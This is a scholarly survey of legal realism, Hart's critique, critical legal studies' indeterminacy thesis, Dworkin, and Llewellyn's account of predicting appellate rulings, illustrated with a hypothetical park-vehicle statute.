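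Felix Cohen deeply distrusted judicial opinions but was confident that decisions could be predicted. His 1935 article "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" opens with a German jurist's dream of a heaven for legal theorists, where concepts such as property and good faith exist in perfect purity, free of any contact with human life. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant* reprints the passage. Cohen thought courts too often reasoned as if legal concepts really were that detached from human life. In his best-known example, a court had to decide whether someone could sue a Pennsylvania company in New York. The judges asked whether the company was "in" New York, as though a corporation had a location one could inspect, when they might have asked what hardship allowing or barring the suit would cause.

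Yet Cohen also objected to the hunch theory, because it magnified what was personal and accidental in judging. He wrote that the law is not a product of "judicial bellyaches". Judges come from a narrow group, have much the same training and work under the same institutional controls, so their decisions show regularities.

The label "realist" obscures this disagreement, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to rely on a ruling. Suppose the court acquits the cyclist in an opinion about the dictionary meaning of "vehicle", but the dictionary had nothing to do with the decision. If the judge acquitted her because she reminded him of his daughter, the next cyclist can infer almost nothing from the case. If judges in general regard slow, quiet machines as harmless, the next cyclist is probably safe, and so is the man on roller skates, even though the published reason is false in both cases.

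The two views also differ on whether adding judges to a panel guards against error. It helps if the errors come from individual quirks, which tend to cancel out, but it does little about a response that all the judges share. If that shared response is mistaken, a unanimous court is no more reassuring than a single judge.

Frank's drunk-driver example fits Oliphant's view better than Frank's own. If personality were the main influence, we would not expect courts in different states to reach roughly the same punishment by opposite legal routes. Frank attributed the disagreement among the realists to the different courts they knew. He pointed out that he and Hutcheson, who had long experience of trials, were less confident than Oliphant or Llewellyn that the personal element could be reduced. A trial judge watches people contradict each other, while appellate judges mostly read about facts that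 someone else has already sorted into familiar types. Each side may have been largely right about the courts it knew.

### Can the law train a hunch?

John Dickinson, a critic of Frank, argued in 1931 that a lawyer who knows the relevant rule can often predict the ruling without knowing anything about the judge's psychology. Frank thought a student who believed this would be "needlessly baffled" in practice. But Dickinson could be right even if every judge decides by hunch, as long as the hunches come from long experience with the rules.

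Psychological work on expertise makes this plausible. Berger's *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (2013) cites researchers who define intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" of a pattern stored in memory. Ralli's *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (2025) similarly treats intuition as a skill that guides the focus of a person's work. A judge who has read several hundred cases on statutory interpretation may sense that an argument fails before she can say why, as a mechanic may hear that an engine is faulty. The rule she later cites against the argument did help to produce her answer, through her training.

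So a judge who reaches the result first and finds the reason afterwards has not necessarily rationalized. That depends on whether her hunch would have been different if the law had been different. If she would still have felt that the cyclist must go free had the park statute banned "bicycles and other vehicles", then her hunch did not depend on the statute, however naturally it came to mind when she wrote the opinion.

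Training explains hard cases less completely. Berger grants that recognition can mislead, since the remembered pattern may not fit the new problem. Lawyers also learn to follow both a statute's words and its purpose, so when the two conflict, training alone may not explain why one of them won. The shared sense of fairness that Oliphant and Llewellyn described also comes partly from professional life, but it is not a rule the judge could cite.

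### Hart's objections

Some of the realists' boldest claims were about law itself. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank reasoned that if law consists of judges' decisions, and hunches produce those decisions, then "Whatever produces the judge's hunches makes the law." Hart attacked this way of talking in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and his attack became the standard criticism of the realists.

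He argued that nobody can consistently accept that courts exist while denying that rules do, because a court is a group of people whom rules authorize to decide disputes. Without those rules, a judge would have an opinion about the case but no power to acquit anyone. So law cannot consist only of decisions.

The finality of a court's decision also does not make it the standard for deciding cases. Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The players must accept the scorer's ruling, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can make mistakes. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Similarly, a supreme court can misread the park statute and still bind everyone. Holmes's definition has a related problem when a judge uses it, because a judge who asks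 what the law requires is not trying to predict her own behaviour.

Hart was not troubled by open texture, because he insisted that rules also have a settled core. The park statute remains a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. He thought the rule-sceptic was sometimes a "disappointed absolutist", who finds that rules are less perfect than a formalist would wish and concludes that there are no rules.

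Hart's remaining objection is that a judge who decides on a hunch can still be following a rule, just as a driver who brakes at a red light without thinking is still obeying one. For Hart, the evidence that someone is following a rule is that she would cite it if challenged, generally conforms to it, and criticizes herself and others for breaking it. Some judges may pick a result and then pretend that a rule led them to it, but Hart thought that most either consciously try to follow the rules or, if they decide intuitively, are already disposed to observe the rules they cite.

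This is convincing about the red light, and probably about most of the cases Hutcheson decided by rule of thumb, but less so about contested appeals. A judge who rationalizes will also cite a rule when challenged, so that part of the test does not distinguish her from a judge who obeys the rule. Whether she follows the rule when she dislikes the result is better evidence. Even that does not help much with the cyclist, since a judge could honestly cite either the statute's text or its purpose.

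### Were the realists defining law?

Leiter replies that Hart mistook the realists' question for his own. *What is a realist theory of law?* argues that the American realists had no interest in analysing the ordinary concept of law and hardly knew such a project existed. They wanted to explain how judges decide contested cases, chiefly on appeal. Leiter adds that anyone who claims that legal reasons fail to settle a case must already be able to tell legal reasons from other reasons. The realists' main argument therefore assumes a theory of law and cannot replace one. On this reading, Hart's points about the scorer and the settled core are true, and the realists had no need to deny them.

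Frank's later conduct gives Leiter some support. In a preface to a later printing of *Law and the Modern Mind*, he withdrew his definition of law, and he apparently didn't think the rest of the book depended on it. But in 1931 he had cared about the definition a great deal. *Are Judges Human?* begins by attacking law schools for equating law with rules, because students who learn that only rules are law will neglect everything else that influences a court. This is more a claim about what lawyers should study than an analysis of the concept of law, though it was understandable for Hart to read Frank literally.

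Several scholars think Leiter makes the realists' views tidier than they were. *Is there a Naturalistic Alternative?* (2014) calls his reading charitable and notes that Cohen and Oliphant dismissed the language of opinions without limiting this to hard appeals. Malagoli's *Muddle-headed lawyers?* (2019) finds more philosophical interest in Cohen than Leiter does. *Judging Rationally* (2021) objects that confining the problem to appeals leaves out Frank's doubts about fact-finding.

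Michael Steven Green and Hanoch Dagan hold that the realists did have a theory of law. Green reads them as denying that judges have a reason to follow a rule merely because it is law. Leiter thinks this is wrong both as a reading of the texts and as philosophy, though he credits Green with stating a precise thesis. Dagan thinks the realists saw law as a set of institutions that have to accommodate power and reason, science and craft, and tradition and progress. If he is right, a theory of how judges fill gaps is only a small part of what the realists offered.

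The texts support both sides, because the realists were lawyers writing polemics and did not keep the two subjects apart. Etchemendy believes that they thought they had refuted the orthodox view of law fairly completely, but that their practical programme required much less. A lawyer can accept that judges never make law and that every legal question has a right answer, and still need to study what courts do when that answer can't be found. This seems the most defensible form of realism, and Hart's objections to defining law as decisions do not apply to it. Hart's argument about intuition still applies, because it concerns how judges decide. A realist who says that hunches decide appeals has to show that the law did not itself produce those hunches.

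## Did critical legal scholars show that law can justify any result?

Holmes wanted judges to weigh social advantage openly, and Cohen wanted them to ask what hardship a ruling would cause. The critical legal scholars of the 1970s and 1980s doubted that this would settle much. Duncan Kennedy, one of the movement's leaders, argued that the values a judge must weigh fall into two opposing sets, and that nothing in the law ranks one above the other. The movement also made the problem more political. Coleman and Leiter observe in *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority* that the realists do not seem to have doubted that government by law could be legitimate. Many critical scholars did doubt it, because they thought legal reasoning made unjust arrangements look necessary.

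### Two visions in one body of law

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, Kennedy (1976) described two ways of arguing about private law, which covers contracts, property and injuries between private parties. Individualist arguments appeal to self-reliance, and altruist arguments to duties of sharing and sacrifice. Suppose a company sells a power lawnmower under a contract that disclaims responsibility for defects, and the mower injures the buyer. An individualist judge would enforce the disclaimer because the buyer agreed to it, while an altruist judge would refuse because she thinks a seller owes its customers more than the contract requires.

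Kennedy denied that the first judge applies existing law while the second makes new law. If the legislature has said nothing about lawnmowers, a judge who enforces the disclaimer is giving effect to the will of the parties, or of the stronger party, rather than deferring to the legislature. Earlier cases do not settle the matter either, because they form an unstable compromise that one lawyer can read as a defence of individual freedom and another as a slow movement towards shared responsibility. Kennedy concluded that the judge must take a side, and that she can justify her choice only by "a circular statement of commitment" to it.

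Kennedy found the same conflict in the choice between rules and standards. A rule that people can make binding contracts at 21 is easy to apply and leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it shuts out some mature twenty-year-olds and lets in some immature adults. A standard based on each person's maturity serves the purpose better but gives officials more discretion. He associated rules with individualism and standards with altruism, so on his view being strict does not make a judge neutral.

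Some of Kennedy's contemporaries thought judges could use economics to decide neutrally, by choosing whichever rule was efficient. Kennedy replied that people bargain from the legal rights they already have. If injured buyers have a right to compensation, the company can offer a lower price to those who give it up. If they have no such right, buyers can pay extra for a guarantee. Free bargaining produces an efficient result from either starting point, so the judge cannot use efficiency to choose between them. Bargaining has costs, and an economist may advise the judge to correct for them. Kennedy answered that the judge would first need to know which starting point was good, which is the question she was trying to answer.

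Roberto Unger, a colleague of Kennedy's at Harvard, found a similar conflict in political philosophy. Moyn (2024) writes in *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies* that Unger's 1975 book *Knowledge and Politics* portrayed liberalism as a way of thinking torn by contradictions it could not resolve. Unger soon abandoned that view, but Kennedy developed a version of it. In 1979 he described a "fundamental contradiction" in which relations with others are both necessary to our freedom and incompatible with it.

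"Contradiction" is too strong a word here. In logic, anything follows from a real contradiction. Suppose the law held both that a bicycle is a vehicle and that it is not. The first statement implies that either a bicycle is a vehicle or the park keeper must go to jail. The second statement rules out the first alternative, so the park keeper must go to jail. Coleman and Leiter accept that such a legal system would justify any result, but they point out that legal sources are rarely contradictory in this strict sense. Needing other people while fearing them is a tension, and a body of law can be a reasonable compromise between competing principles.

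Competing principles still sometimes leave a case open, as Coleman and Leiter agree, because there may be no common scale for weighing them. But Kennedy's argument was about occasions when a judge has to make law, by filling a gap or reconciling an old doctrine with new ideas. His remark that "there is no core" meant that every such occasion raises the conflict between individualism and altruism, but he did not show that every case is such an occasion.

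### Can a rule settle its own meaning?

Other critical scholars used an argument that, if it works, applies to every rule. In *Breaking the Rules?*, Arulanantham identifies James Boyle, Charles Yablon and the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet as its main users and traces it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Coleman and Leiter explain it with an arithmetical example from Saul Kripke, whose interpretation of Wittgenstein is influential but disputed.

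Suppose a woman has only added numbers below 57, and someone now asks her for 57 + 65. We expect her to say 122, but her past answers also fit a different rule, "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that no fact about her past behaviour or her state of mind makes it true that she meant addition all along. If this is right, a court's past uses of the word "vehicle" also fit the rule that blue cars are not vehicles on Tuesdays. Adding a definition does not help, because the words in the definition raise the same problem.

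The legal scholar Frank Michelman gave the standard reply that a traveller who walks towards a signpost's butt instead of its point has misread it, even though nothing on the signpost explains which end to follow. Coleman and Leiter similarly reply that the argument is about where meaning comes from, and that meaning can still be quite definite if it comes from a community's shared practice. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, compares the Tuesday rule to the possibility that we are all brains in vats, which nobody acts on even though it can't be disproved.

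Tushnet could accept much of this, since he held that our expectations about easy cases come from society rather than from the words themselves. He also thought judges could read the U.S. Constitution as requiring socialism, but that their socialization stops them. Arulanantham adds that Wittgenstein's account of correctness depends on features of arithmetic and everyday language that law may not share. This difficulty is serious in the bicycle case, where lawyers have no settled practice to appeal to. It is much less serious if the defendant drove a truck through the park, a case the strong thesis must also cover.

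### A judge who wants to acquit

A decade after his article on private law, Kennedy (1986), in *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, imagined himself as a judge deciding a case in which "the law" at first seemed to conflict with "how-I-want-to-come-out".

Suppose the truck driver was taking blankets to people sleeping in the park, and the judge wants to acquit him. At first the statute seems to rule this out. She looks for an exception for emergencies, tries narrow readings of the precedents and asks what the legislature was worried about. She can't know in advance whether any of this will work. After a week she may have an argument that other lawyers would take seriously, and the statute no longer seems to rule out an acquittal. Or every argument may sound weak even to her, and she must either convict him or acquit him without a respectable legal reason.

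The law constrains Kennedy's judge, but she learns how much only by working against it. Rasulov, in *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis*, says that on this view a rule has at most the "inert force of worked matter", much like the resistance timber gives a carpenter. Hutcheson described judges who wait for a hunch and then find a category for it, but Kennedy's judge may fail to find one.

Kennedy's case is imaginary, so it does not show how often this happens. At least one sitting judge, Almeida Ribeiro (2024), recognizes the experience. In *A Constitutional Judge at Work*, which he modeled on Kennedy's essay, he describes his work on Portugal's Constitutional Court as an experience of both freedom and constraint. This is still introspection, which Hutcheson gave reasons to distrust. And if a judge fails to find a good argument for the truck driver, it is hard to tell whether none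 exists or the judge needed another month. Kennedy's account therefore does not directly support the claim that doctrine can justify any ruling.

### Legal reasoning as a disguise for politics

Many critical scholars also held that legal reasoning conceals political choices and so protects the people who benefit from them. Solum calls this the mystification thesis. David Kairys, who edited a collection of the movement's essays, wrote that following precedent "serves to disguise enormous discretion". If the court in the lawnmower case says that freedom of contract requires it to enforce the disclaimer, the injured buyer may conclude that nobody chose to make her bear the loss, even though the court chose between two views of what sellers owe buyers.

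Kairys thought that most judges sincerely believed in their own neutrality, but that their backgrounds and training inclined them towards the existing distribution of power. Kennedy (1997), in *The Paradox of American Critical Legalism*, later described an American attitude that combines "utter faith and utter distrust in law". He attributed it to a "viral" strain of ideology critique, the practice of exposing the political interests behind apparently neutral arguments.

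Solum noticed that this claim fits badly with the strong indeterminacy thesis. If doctrine never restricts what a judge can decide, a bias hidden in doctrine cannot force her into a bad ruling. Boyle, a critical scholar himself, had raised the same problem. A critic could answer that doctrine does harm by shaping what the public believes. But the critical scholar Jay Feinman pointed out that first-year law students arrive knowing almost nothing about contract doctrine, and it is hard to see how a doctrine could mislead people who have never heard of it. Solum thought the mystification thesis would be stronger without the indeterminacy thesis, because if biased doctrine does decide cases, there is a good reason to change it.

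### Did the movement hold one thesis?

Rasulov finds two accounts of indeterminacy in the movement's writings. The first traces it to legal concepts such as "property" and "consent", which lawyers can validly interpret in so many ways that a rule that uses them settles little. Tushnet's example was the right to autonomy. Almost everybody accepts it in the abstract, but it supports a particular outcome only if we also assume social arrangements that another believer in autonomy might reject. The second account, which Rasulov attributes to Kennedy and Peter Gabel, treats indeterminacy as an experience. A statute that looks clear to a layperson may look ambiguous to a lawyer with a cause to advance.

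Rasulov thinks the two accounts are compatible because lawyers' own work makes a rule seem open or settled. Campaigners, scholars and judges spend years writing briefs, articles and opinions that widen or narrow the ways a rule can be read. How open the rule seems at any moment depends on how long and how hard people have argued over it.

Moyn draws a different distinction, between whether legal texts are open to more than one interpretation and whether a society could do without the particular laws it has. A market economy probably needs some contract law, for example, but not necessarily the one that enforces lawnmower disclaimers. The legal historian Robert Gordon was mainly concerned with the second question. Courts can be quite predictable even when a society could do without the laws they apply, and Moyn himself holds that law is often determinate enough to serve oppression routinely.

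Some critical legal scholars defended the strong thesis that law can justify any result. Solum quotes Clare Dalton's claim that opposing legal arguments "can be made with equal force", and Yablon's that an experienced advocate can find controlling authority for "any position a client wishes to maintain". Moyn therefore seems too generous in saying that no leading member of the movement even asked whether anything constrains legal interpretation. Solum acknowledges, however, that Kennedy's 1976 article was much more cautious.

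### The argument from easy cases

A single counterexample refutes the strong thesis, and Solum offers several. For example, the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and walking a dog does not violate the antitrust laws, which deal with monopolies and price-fixing. A critic may reply that the dog's owner could be breaking some other law, perhaps by jaywalking. But the critic has to invent a new fact to say so, which would be unnecessary if the original facts were enough for a conviction.

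The critics Girardeau Spann and Gary Peller challenged one of the most familiar examples, the constitutional rule that the president must be at least thirty-five. They suggested that the age might stand for a level of maturity, so a court could admit a precocious candidate of thirty-four. Solum replied that even this reading would exclude a very immature eleven-year-old. He also doubted that the reading was a practical possibility, since nothing known about eighteenth-century usage suggests that the drafters meant anything but a number.

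Joseph Singer, another critical scholar, explained easy cases differently. He accepted that lawyers can often predict rulings, but thought they do so by knowing the institution, the customs of the community and the judge's role and ideology. In Arulanantham's example, everyone knows that no judge will sentence a jaywalker to death, but a realist can say this is because judges would find the sentence monstrous, whatever the rules allow.

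Singer's explanation is about what causes rulings, so it does not support the strong thesis, which is about what doctrine can justify. Even if shared politics led every judge to dismiss a case against the dog's owner, it would not follow that the antitrust laws could justify convicting her. The explanation also looks incomplete as an account of causes. In the jaywalker's case, law and morals support the same result, so we cannot tell which one produces it. The constitutional age limits are more informative, because no political outlook would lead judges to exactly thirty-five for the president, thirty for a senator and twenty-five for a representative. If officials and courts accept a woman of twenty-eight as a representative and reject her as a senator, the text must be having some effect.

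Judges may well follow the text here only because they share a political commitment to following clear texts, as a critic could say, but then doctrine affects the ruling through that commitment. Solum makes a similar point against Singer's list of influences. Someone who thinks doctrine has no effect on rulings has to explain how the other influences produce the ruling without it, and why judges so often report that the rules constrain them.

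Gordon also replied that critics of law never meant to deny that some cases are easy, only that the conventions making them easy are necessary. Those conventions could change with "a shift in the direction of political winds". Rasulov's account explains how this might happen. Suppose every lawyer now agrees that the park statute covers bicycles. A cycling association could spend ten years bringing test cases and publishing articles about the purpose of the law, until lawyers disputed what had once seemed certain.

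This is a good description of how some areas of law change, but it does not support the strong thesis. Rasulov himself says that no single judge or scholar can make such a change, and that nobody can make it overnight. The judge who hears the cyclist's case next week, before the campaign has begun, still faces an easy case. Solum adds that although nearly any rule could mean something else in some imaginable world, only realistic possibilities matter to the people in court. In a later summary of the article, Solum allowed that every case might become indeterminate if political conditions supported it, but thought this weaker claim lacked the force of the original.

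### What Solum concedes

Solum accepts that doctrine underdetermines the result in many actual cases. Even in a routine traffic case, the law may let the judge choose the fine within a range. In some cases either party could win under a valid reading of the law, though the court still cannot rule for a stranger to the case.

Some critics took a middle position, that all the important cases are indeterminate. Tushnet wrote that in any interesting case a reasonably skilled lawyer can reach whatever result he or she wants. Solum asked what "interesting" means. If an interesting case is one where the law gives no clear answer, the claim is true by definition. If it is one that greatly affects people's lives, the claim is false, because clear rules govern many transactions on which people's livelihoods depend.

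Tushnet suggested that Supreme Court cases are interesting on any reasonable definition. But the Court usually declines to hear a case if the law is clear, so its docket is a poor sample for measuring how much of the law is in doubt. Law professors then choose the most disputed decisions for their casebooks. Solum suspected that critical scholars, most of whom had gone straight from studying these books to teaching from them, overestimated how much of the law is in doubt.

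### Does authority need a single right answer?

Coleman and Leiter distinguish four strengths of the indeterminacy thesis. In the strongest, legal reasons never justify any ruling; in the second, they justify every ruling; in the third, they never justify exactly one ruling; and in the weakest, they fail to justify exactly one in important or hard cases. Solum's easy cases refute the first three, but Coleman and Leiter suggest that a critic could rely on the weakest by arguing that the legitimacy of courts depends on the hard cases they actually have to decide. If the law would have supported acquitting the cyclist equally well, she can ask what right the court had to convict her.

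Coleman and Leiter agree that the law sometimes leaves hard cases open, but they deny that this destroys its authority. Law should be determinate partly so that people have notice of what it requires and can comply. For that, they only need to be able to predict how courts will rule. If lawyers know that courts treat bicycles as vehicles, the woman can leave hers at the gate, even if the statute supports the opposite reading equally well.

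This answer works only if the prediction depends on something she can change. Suppose everyone knows that a court convicts cyclists from one ethnic group and acquits the rest. Its rulings are perfectly predictable, but the people it convicts had no fair chance to avoid conviction, because they would have had to give up a freedom that everyone else keeps. Arulanantham similarly reads the realists, among whom he counts the critical scholars, as attacking the legitimacy of the legal system and not the predictability of its rulings.

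A further worry is that the state punishes people based on these rulings. Coleman and Leiter reply that a judge can have good reasons for a ruling even if those reasons don't exclude every alternative. People often disagree rationally about morals, and a choice between conflicting norms is not arbitrary if the judge can defend it against the other choice. They concede that in some cases no outcome is uniquely defensible. The court's authority in those cases has to rest on something other than having the best answer, such as the need for somebody to end the dispute.

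### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin thought that judges run out of legal reasons much less often than either the critics or Hart supposed. In his early work, as Coleman and Leiter describe it, he argued that the law includes moral principles as well as rules, and that a judge's main task is to discover which party already had a right to win. If one party always has that right, every case has a right answer. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman learning and patience, who could find that answer by identifying the principles that show the whole body of law in its best light. Hercules would ask whether the park statute makes better sense as a protection for pedestrians or as a ban on engines. He would also consider how each reading fits the principle that people should have fair warning before the state punishes them.

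Adding principles gives judges more to reason with, but may also give them more to disagree about. Coleman and Leiter point out that "fair" and "equal" are vague words too, and that a legal system with more sources has fewer gaps but more conflicts. Judges also disagree about which principles fit the law best. Kennedy's individualist and altruist can each give an account of contract law that fits many of the cases and shows them in what they consider the best light.

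Dworkin can answer, as Beale could, that disagreement does not prove that both sides are equally right. That is correct, but Coleman and Leiter leave open whether one side is right, because that depends on whether moral questions have right answers. On their reading, Dworkin later dropped the claim that every case has a single right answer, though he still thought that nearly all do.

Even if he was right, no real judge has Hercules's abilities. The existence of a right answer in a hard case does not show that the judge found it, especially if an equally able colleague has dissented. So a modest version of the critics' complaint survives the failure of the strong thesis. A court that says the law compelled its ruling in such a case presents a disputable judgment as if no judgment had been needed. The judge in the lawnmower case could instead write that the earlier decisions support both sides,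 and that she is enforcing the disclaimer because she thinks adults should keep their bargains. The injured buyer would still lose, but her lawyer would know what to argue against on appeal.

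## Why did Llewellyn think appellate rulings could be predicted?

Llewellyn began *The Common Law Tradition: Deciding Appeals* (1960) with his worry that American lawyers had lost faith in their courts, which he called a crisis in confidence. Practising lawyers lamented that precedent was dead. About two thirds of law students seemed to assume that if logic does not dictate the outcome of an appeal, the judges do as they please. Two of the judges who discussed the book in *The "Reckonability" of Appeals* (Slesser, Ilsley and Kelly, 1963), one English and one Canadian, were surprised because they knew of no such discontent at home.

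Llewellyn agreed with the students that precedent leaves judges plenty of room, as his list of 64 techniques shows. But he thought a good lawyer can often predict how a court will rule, even when it could lawfully rule the other way.

Llewellyn called *The Common Law Tradition* a product of legal realism, by which he meant a method of looking afresh at what courts do and then checking the results. Covell (2000), in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*, sees the book as a substantial retreat from the radical realism of the 1930s. Rohan (1963), in an article also called *The Common Law Tradition*, thinks Llewellyn's views hardly changed, and finds an outline of the book in *The Bramble Bush*, written thirty years earlier. Rohan seems closer to the truth, because Llewellyn already held in *The Case Law System in America*, first published in German in 1933, that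 the outcome of legal disputes is predictable "to a truly amazing degree".

### How much prediction is enough?

Llewellyn used the word "reckonability" for how far an experienced lawyer can foresee an appellate ruling. He treated it as a matter of degree, between pure chance and certainty, and thought a lawyer should be able to regard an appeal as at least a good business risk. He considered appeals far more reckonable than anyone should expect of disputes "self-selected for their toughness", and reckonable enough for skilled lawyers to make useful judgments about likelihoods. Julius Cohen (1962), in *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways*, compares this kind of prediction to a merchant's sense of what the public will buy, which rests on experience and not on statistics.

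Llewellyn estimated that about eight in ten appeals had a foregone conclusion. Benjamin Cardozo, the New York judge who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, had said nine in ten. By Llewellyn's estimate, a lawyer who recognized the foregone appeals and tossed a coin over the rest would be right about nine times in ten. So she could have an excellent record without any insight into difficult appeals. Llewellyn thought the steadiness of the courts over decades was little comfort to somebody with a case pending, and he hoped to help lawyers with the particular appeal in front of them.

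### The fourteen steadying factors

Llewellyn named fourteen features of American appellate courts that make their rulings more regular. Covell explains each of them:

1. Law-conditioned officials: the judges are trained and experienced lawyers.
2. Legal doctrine: statutes, precedents and legal principles frame the discussion.
3. Known doctrinal techniques: lawyers recognize certain ways of handling those materials as correct.
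4. Responsibility for justice: judges feel a duty to reach a just result.
5. One single right answer: judges work on the premise that each case has one.
6. An opinion of the court: the court publishes its grounds.
7. A frozen record from below: the parties cannot add new facts.
8. Issues limited, sharpened and phrased in advance: lawyers put the dispute into explicit legal questions.
9. Adversary argument by counsel: each side presents its authorities and attacks the other's.
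10. Group decision: several judges decide together.
11. Judicial security and honesty: judges have protection from people who dislike their rulings.
12. A known bench: lawyers can study the habits and past votes of the judges.
13. The general period-style: judges of a given time share a way of going about the work.
14. Professional judicial office: the position itself puts pressure on whoever holds it.

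Several of these factors limit what can happen in an appeal. In the cyclist's appeal, the facts are fixed and the lawyers have narrowed the dispute to whether a bicycle is a vehicle under the statute, so the judges are unlikely to decide it on another ground. They are trained to consider the statute's words, its purpose and the earlier cases, and to ignore irrelevant details such as the bicycle's colour. They also know which ways of reading a precedent other lawyers will accept. Someone with the same training can therefore list the likely arguments before the hearing.

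Other factors make one judge's oddities less likely to decide the case. A judge who cannot stand cyclists has to persuade colleagues who don't mind them. Llewellyn thought groups take a broader view and are less given to extremes than individuals, and that new judges gradually pick up the ways of the court they join. The judges also publish an opinion, and later courts will apply its grounds to other people, so they have to consider what their reading of "vehicle" would mean for people with prams and wheelchairs.

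Llewellyn gave most weight to the judge's professional office. A judge is supposed to handle precedents faithfully and to be honest and impartial, and Llewellyn believed that holding the office tends to make people behave that way. The judge must also try to see the matter fairly on behalf of what Llewellyn called "All-of-Us", not just the two parties.

Llewellyn qualified nearly every item on his list. Doctrine often supports a decision either way, and the accepted techniques leave wide discretion. The wish to do justice can conflict with the pressure to follow doctrine. Judges sometimes sense facts missing from the record and react to them, and judges who hold the same office still differ greatly in personality. Llewellyn did not believe that every case has one right answer, but looking for one may still make a judge's decisions steadier.

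The list supports Frank's explanation that he and Llewellyn disagreed about prediction because they knew different courts. The New York magistrates Frank knew had neither a frozen record nor colleagues to outvote them. But the English judge Henry Slesser noticed that Llewellyn never discusses how American judges get their jobs. Some are elected and others appointed, which could affect how secure they feel and how similar they are.

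A lawyer can't predict which side will win from any of the factors, because a frozen record and a panel of judges, for example, are present in every appeal. To forecast a particular ruling, Llewellyn relied mainly on the way courts write their opinions and on what he called situation sense.

### The Grand Style and the Formal Style

Llewellyn thought American judges had worked in two main styles. In the Grand Style, which prevailed from about 1800 to the 1870s, judges welcomed precedents but tested them before following them. They considered the reputation of the judge who wrote the earlier opinion, whether the rule fitted a sensible broader principle, and what its consequences would be. In the Formal Style, which took over from the 1880s, the rules were supposed to decide the case, and policy was the legislature's business. Judges wrote their opinions as deductions, with an air of "single-line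 inevitability". Llewellyn believed that this style had been declining since about 1920 and that many courts were returning to the Grand Style.

Llewellyn thought rulings in the Formal Style were harder to predict, even though that style seems to leave less to the judge. Suppose a court upholds the cyclist's conviction on the ground that anything on wheels that carries a person is a vehicle, so a bicycle is one. A lawyer then has to advise a roller skater, a child's parents and a man in a wheelchair. The rule covers all three. She suspects that the court would balk at convicting the man in the wheelchair, but she can't tell from the opinion where the court would stop applying the rule.

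Suppose instead that the court upholds the conviction because the statute protects people on foot from things that move too fast for them to avoid. The lawyer can tell the man in the wheelchair not to worry and advise the skater to slow down. Covell quotes Llewellyn's reasons for expecting rulings based on a rule's purpose to be easier to predict in general. A judge who has to satisfy both the words of a rule and its purpose has fewer acceptable answers to choose from. She also faces fewer conflicts between what the legal authorities seem to require and what seems just, which Llewellyn regarded as a constant source of uncertainty. And when a rule makes sense on its face, even mediocre judges can apply it in much the same way.

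The advantage depends on later judges accepting the stated purpose. If they decide that the statute was meant to keep the park quiet, the advice to the skater was wrong. Llewellyn did not think opinions normally report how judges reached their decisions, so the stated purpose may not be why the court ruled as it did. It can still help a lawyer predict the next case if later judges accept it.

Unlike Llewellyn, J. L. Ilsley, the chief justice of Nova Scotia, thought English appeals must be more predictable than American ones, because English courts at the time had to follow their own earlier decisions much more strictly. Neither man counted how many forecasts succeeded under the two approaches, so we can only judge whose reasoning is more plausible. Llewellyn's seems better when no precedent quite fits the case, and Ilsley's when one does.

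The bicycle case is also harder for Llewellyn's theory than most, because it involves a statute. According to Becht, Llewellyn thought the formal manner had lasted longest in statutory cases, where judges often believed they had no power to consider what made sense. He found it much harder to predict whether good sense would prevail in those cases than in case law.

### Situation sense and the broken wheel

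Situation sense is a trained feel for which recurring type of situation a case presents and what outcome suits that type. One of Llewellyn's examples is *MacPherson v. Buick*, which New York's highest court decided in 1916. A wooden wheel on a Buick collapsed and the owner was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to the owner. Under the usual rule, a careless manufacturer was liable only to the party it had contracted with, here the dealer.

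A judge with situation sense first sets aside what Llewellyn called "fireside equities", details that arouse sympathy for one side but are not typical of such disputes. It should not matter, for example, that the plaintiff is a widow and the defendant a railway. In the Buick case, Judge Bartlett pointed out that the company had bought eighty thousand wheels from the same supplier and none had been found to contain defective wood. Llewellyn treated this as a fireside equity in Buick's favour.

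The judge then asks what kind of situation remains. A national manufacturer sells a product through dealers to members of the public, who will be injured if it is badly made. The old rule looks strange in this situation because it protects the dealer, who is unlikely to be in the car when the wheel breaks, but not the buyer. A sensible rule for all such cases would make the manufacturer answerable to the people it expects to use the product. The court ruled for the owner in an opinion by Cardozo.

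A lawyer who understood the case in these terms could have made a reasonable forecast about a defective ladder or boiler. She might even have foreseen the British ruling sixteen years later on the snail in the ginger beer. But the British judges were divided, so the sense of the situation was not equally plain to everyone.

Judges have no rule for how broadly to describe a situation. Llewellyn advised them to go only as far as they were sure they understood the facts of life involved, and to choose the narrower description if in doubt. He also admitted that situation sense predicts some rulings better than others. When an established rule fits the situation, a lawyer can foresee both the result and the direction in which the law will develop. When it doesn't fit, the result depends on other things, such as how well the rule is drafted. He thought the best rules, whose wording shows both a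 sound reason and a clear scope, were rare.

### Whose sense is it?

Llewellyn took his account of the source of situation sense from Levin Goldschmidt, a German historian of commercial law. Goldschmidt wrote that every pattern of facts in ordinary life "carries within itself its appropriate, natural rules", which lawmakers have to uncover. Becht called this controversial metaphysics, but thought Llewellyn could do without it as long as judges have some moral knowledge to apply. Becht also admitted to only a tentative grasp of situation sense, and suspected that people can learn it only by using it.

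Rohan tried to work out from Llewellyn's examples how a judge would use it, and had difficulty with the example of the wheels. Eighty thousand sound wheels are surely some evidence that Buick had chosen its supplier carefully. A judge can call that fact irrelevant only after deciding what the case is about, and Llewellyn gives no method for sorting the facts before then.

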